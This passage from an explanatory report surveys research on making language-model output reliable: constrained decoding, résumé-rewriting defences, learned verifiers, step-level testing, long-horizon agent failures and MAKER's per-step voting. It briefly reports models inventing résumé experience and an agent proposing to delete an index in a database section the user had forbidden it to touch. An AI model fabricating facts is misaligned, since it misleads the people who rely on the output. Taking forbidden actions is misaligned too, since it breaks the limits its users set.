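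Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that constrained decoding never makes the correct answer less likely, as long as the format permits that answer and the preceding reasoning stays the same. The answer's new probability is its old one divided by the product of the $Z_t$ along its path, none of which exceeds 1. In the example, the probability stays at 40%. However, most of the remaining errors, which were visible before, now look like valid invoices. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this outcome "wrong answer, valid schema" (a schema describes the required fields) and raises it mainly as a concern for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

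### Do format rules make answers worse?

Lee and colleagues compared free text with four formats, including JSON, which stores data in named fields. On tests of mathematics, science and logic, six open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when the prompt specified a format and to 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the format instruction. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 56% to 92%.

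One likely reason is that models write out less of their working when they have to fill in fields. The structured replies were shorter than the free-text replies to the same questions 71% of the time. When the model answered freely and reformatted its answer in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. Using two calls roughly doubles the number of tokens.

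Newer models may not need the second call. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But when constrained decoding forced GPT-5.4 nano to use XML, another format with labelled fields, its mathematics score fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation.

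Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or improved accuracy in open models when the prompt and the requested format stayed the same. Their results differ from those of Lee and colleagues, probably in part because of scoring. Nguyen and colleagues counted a right answer as wrong if software couldn't extract it, whereas Lee and colleagues tried to credit right answers in any format. The stricter scoring is more relevant to the shop, because its accounting software can't read a malformed invoice.

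The largest gains came from rules that excluded impossible answers. In one task, models had to join the last letters of several names, and limiting the answer to the right number of letters raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. Constraints on the reasoning were less dependable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped in mathematics but lowered one model's score on a competition test by 6.6%. It therefore seems best to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer.

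### A layered system for rewriting résumés

Applicants use language models to tailor their résumés to job advertisements, and the models sometimes add experience the applicant never had. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, combine five defences against this:

1. The prompt includes the dates of each job and the release dates of technologies, so that a job that ended in 2019 doesn't acquire software from 2022.
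2. A program looks for 257 cloud-computing services and restores the original text if the new version mentions a provider that the old one didn't.
3. Another program counts jobs and bullet points.
4. Rules in the prompt forbid changes to facts such as employers and degrees.
5. A second model reviews the result.

If the structural checks fail three times, the software merges the best attempt with the original so that no job or bullet point disappears.

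The researchers tested the system on 25 synthetic résumés, paired with job advertisements designed to provoke errors. The table shows the incidents that their detectors found with GPT-4.1 nano at temperature 0. A fourth detector, which flags jobs that lost more than one bullet point, found none in these three conditions.

| Defences | New cloud provider | Technology too recent | Changed employer or job title | Incidents per résumé |
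|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 7 | 0 | 2.48 |
| Prompt rules only (layer 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| All five layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.12 |

The fall from 2.48 to 0.12 incidents overstates the effect the study measured. With all five layers active, the count for new cloud providers must be zero, because the same program counts and removes these incidents. Without that category, the total fell from 7 incidents to 3. Two of those three are probably false alarms, since the detector flagged changes such as "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst".

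The number of incidents also varied greatly between résumés. Without defences, the standard deviation was 3.84, larger than the average, and the 95% confidence interval for the average ran from about 1 to 4.

Prompt rules alone did best. Their count of zero cloud-provider incidents is a real measurement because the program that removes such incidents was switched off. Indukuri and Agrawal argue that prompt rules work less well at higher temperatures and with weaker models. That is plausible, but they tested prompt rules alone only with this model at temperature 0. With all five layers, the number of too-recent technologies rose from 1 at temperature 0 to 4 at temperature 1. In one example, the model kept to the dates at temperature 0 but at temperature 1 added experience with vector databases for semantic search to a bank analyst's job from 2017 to 2019.

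A résumé can have a count of zero and still be inaccurate. The detectors don't check for inflated achievements, such as an invented 90% cut in response times. They would also give a perfect score to a system that returned every résumé unchanged.

### Better instructions in an industrial setting

Freeman and colleagues compared five methods of improving a prompt, including the glossary of equipment abbreviations. They ran each method 100 times with GPT-5 at a temperature of 0.7. They then used the same model to judge whether each result was better than the result of a plain prompt.

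| Procedure | Judged better |
|---|---|
| Add structured data about the equipment | 100% |
| Give each part of the task to a separate agent | 80% |
| Add a glossary | 77% |
| Repeat until two successive answers are similar | 75% |
| Extract the facts, then write from them | 34% |

Extracting facts first may have worked poorly because the writing step could use only what the extraction step had captured. A revised version did better in 8 of 10 trials. Splitting a task into steps can therefore make the result worse if the early steps lose information.

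These percentages are weak evidence of accuracy. Each procedure ran on one fixed task, so 100 runs show how consistently it helped on that task but provide little evidence about other tasks. Freeman and colleagues also don't treat a better verdict from the same model as proof of correctness.

### Learning the tests from examples

A program can easily check a sum, but many tasks have no such obvious test. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) has a language model write the tests. Given a set of answers already labelled right or wrong, the model drafts several small Python programs to tell them apart. Over 20 rounds, it examines the answers they misjudged and revises the programs. The final sets contain one to six programs. Unlike a judge model, these programs always give the same verdict on the same answer, and people can read them.

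The table shows results for tests that GPT-5.4 wrote using answers from GPT-4.1. The last column shows results for the same tests on answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The F1 scores combine the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the tests accept, and a perfect score is 100.

| Task | First draft | After revision | On the other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
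| Competition mathematics | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| Programming | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| Calling software functions | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| Following instructions | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

The last column is probably the fairer guide, because the system appears to have revised and scored the tests on the same labelled answers. The tests for mathematics and programming transferred well. For function calls, the revised tests scored the same as the first draft on Gemini's answers, so the improvement was specific to GPT-4.1's mistakes.

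Models can also use the finished tests as a tool while they work, which raised accuracy by up to 17 points.

### Why test every step

On a long task, the timing of a test matters as much as what it can detect. Suppose each step independently has a 1% chance of error, and a perfect test detects every error. If the test runs only at the end, the system has to start again if any step failed. If it runs after every step, the system repeats only the failed step. The table gives the average number of steps the system carries out, including repeats.

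| Length of task | Test only at the end | Test after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 11 | 10.1 |
| 100 steps | 273 | 101 |
| 1,000 steps | 23 million | 1,010 |

Testing each step also keeps wrong results out of the context, where they could lead to more mistakes. If software can't undo an action, the test has to run before the action. With an imperfect test, the risk of an error still grows with the length of the task. If the test misses one error in ten, only about 36% of 1,000-step tasks finish without an error.

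A single test at the end also gives little information about what went wrong. *The Horizon Gap*, which covers 1,547 papers, concludes that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers are turning to measurements of individual steps.

### Where long agent tasks fail

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, which are now old. The agents worked with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers made tasks longer by adding subtasks. Success fell sharply beyond a length that differed between settings. On web tasks, the drop came after only a few added subtasks, while on operating-system and database tasks it came later.

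A judge model sorted the failures into seven types. About 72% arose while the agent was carrying out the task, for example from bad plans, misread instructions or earlier mistakes that carried over. The rest came from limited memory, forgotten constraints or false assumptions. The labels are somewhat subjective. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model's agreement with one human annotator was 0.84.

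Step-level tests suit some of these failures better than others. In one example, an agent builds a table of data but forgets to exclude deleted records, and every later analysis uses that table. A test for deleted records would catch the error before it spread. In another, a user tells the agent never to touch the payments section of a database, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index there. The instruction was still in the context, so repeating it might help, but a program that blocks every command affecting that section is safer.

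A bad plan is harder to catch, because every step can be correct and still lead to the wrong result. Wang and colleagues found that planning errors accounted for a substantial share of failures. They recommend checking and repairing plans during a task and restating earlier constraints.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system that applies error correction at every step. The paper tests it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves.

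MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It leaves out the moves before that one, so the context doesn't grow. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call.

For each step, the software collects answers until one has $k$ more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case for voting, the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

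$$\left(\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}\right)^s$$

The table shows this chance for the 20-disk puzzle when single answers are right 99% of the time.

| Required lead | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | Practically 0 |
| 2 votes | Practically 0 |
| 3 votes | 34% |
| 4 votes | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error at a given step about 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, which made roughly one error per thousand on short answers, so a lead of three was enough. The run took more than three million model calls and finished without a wrong move.

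The formula assumes that every step is equally easy, but a few were much harder than average, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduces this problem by discarding any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asking again. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were too rare to affect average accuracy much. Discarding long and malformed answers did reduce the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Repairing malformed answers would have kept some of these errors. Constrained decoding would have hidden the formatting mistakes that signal an error, as it did when it turned Northfield into Northgate.

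### Why the puzzle suits the method

The Towers of Hanoi meets almost every requirement for voting at each step. The situation fits into a short prompt, and each step has one correct answer under the given strategy. Software can check whether two answers match exactly. The correct answer was also the most likely one at every step, as voting requires.

The researchers supplied the strategy, and choosing one is the hardest part of many tasks. They describe the result as a test of carrying out a plan, not of the insight needed to find one. An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle perfectly, so the experiment is useful as a demonstration of error correction rather than as a practical application.

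A vote among exact texts would never produce a winner for a long report, because there are many good ways to continue a paragraph and two sound drafts will rarely match. A later chapter may depend on details scattered through earlier ones, which a short summary could omit. The writer may also discover halfway through that the outline is wrong. Some parts of the work, such as copying figures into a table or checking dates against a source, can still be small steps with definite answers.

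The researchers have started to extend MAKER by having agents propose ways to divide a task and vote on them. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, which is still a task with one right answer.

### Running several chats and dropping the bad ones

In open-ended work, the user can do the job of the test program. Afaf proposes a wrapper called Branching Chats under Stochastic Adaptive Control, in which the user runs several chats in parallel. After each prompt, the user closes the chats that have gone in an unwanted direction and starts new ones. Afaf compares the user to the driver of a dog sled and the model to the lead dog, which takes over when a chat drifts. The idea of adaptive control is borrowed from fields such as quantitative finance. The paper's abstract reports no measurements.

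*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) provides the closest experimental evidence. Across 30 programming scenarios, branched conversations averaged 8.67 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.46 for ordinary ones. Quality improved in 20 scenarios, stayed the same in nine and fell slightly in one. The largest gains, of one point, came when users explored incompatible designs, which the model tended to mix up in a single conversation. These results support keeping alternatives in separate branches, but the study didn't test whether closing drifting chats improves results.

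Closing a chat that has gone wrong could help when the user can see the error but can't repair it. Suppose each reply has a 10% chance of containing such an error. A single chat then has a 12% chance of reaching 20 turns without one. If the user reads four independent replies at every turn and continues from a good one, the chance rises to 99.8%, but the user has to read 80 replies instead of 20.

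The benefit is much smaller if all the chats drift in the same direction, as they did on average in the experiments on tone and character, because the user can then do no better than choose the one that has drifted least. The user also has to notice the problem. This is easy when the museum guide uses an exclamation mark, but hard when an invoice is for the wrong school, because it looks just like a correct one.
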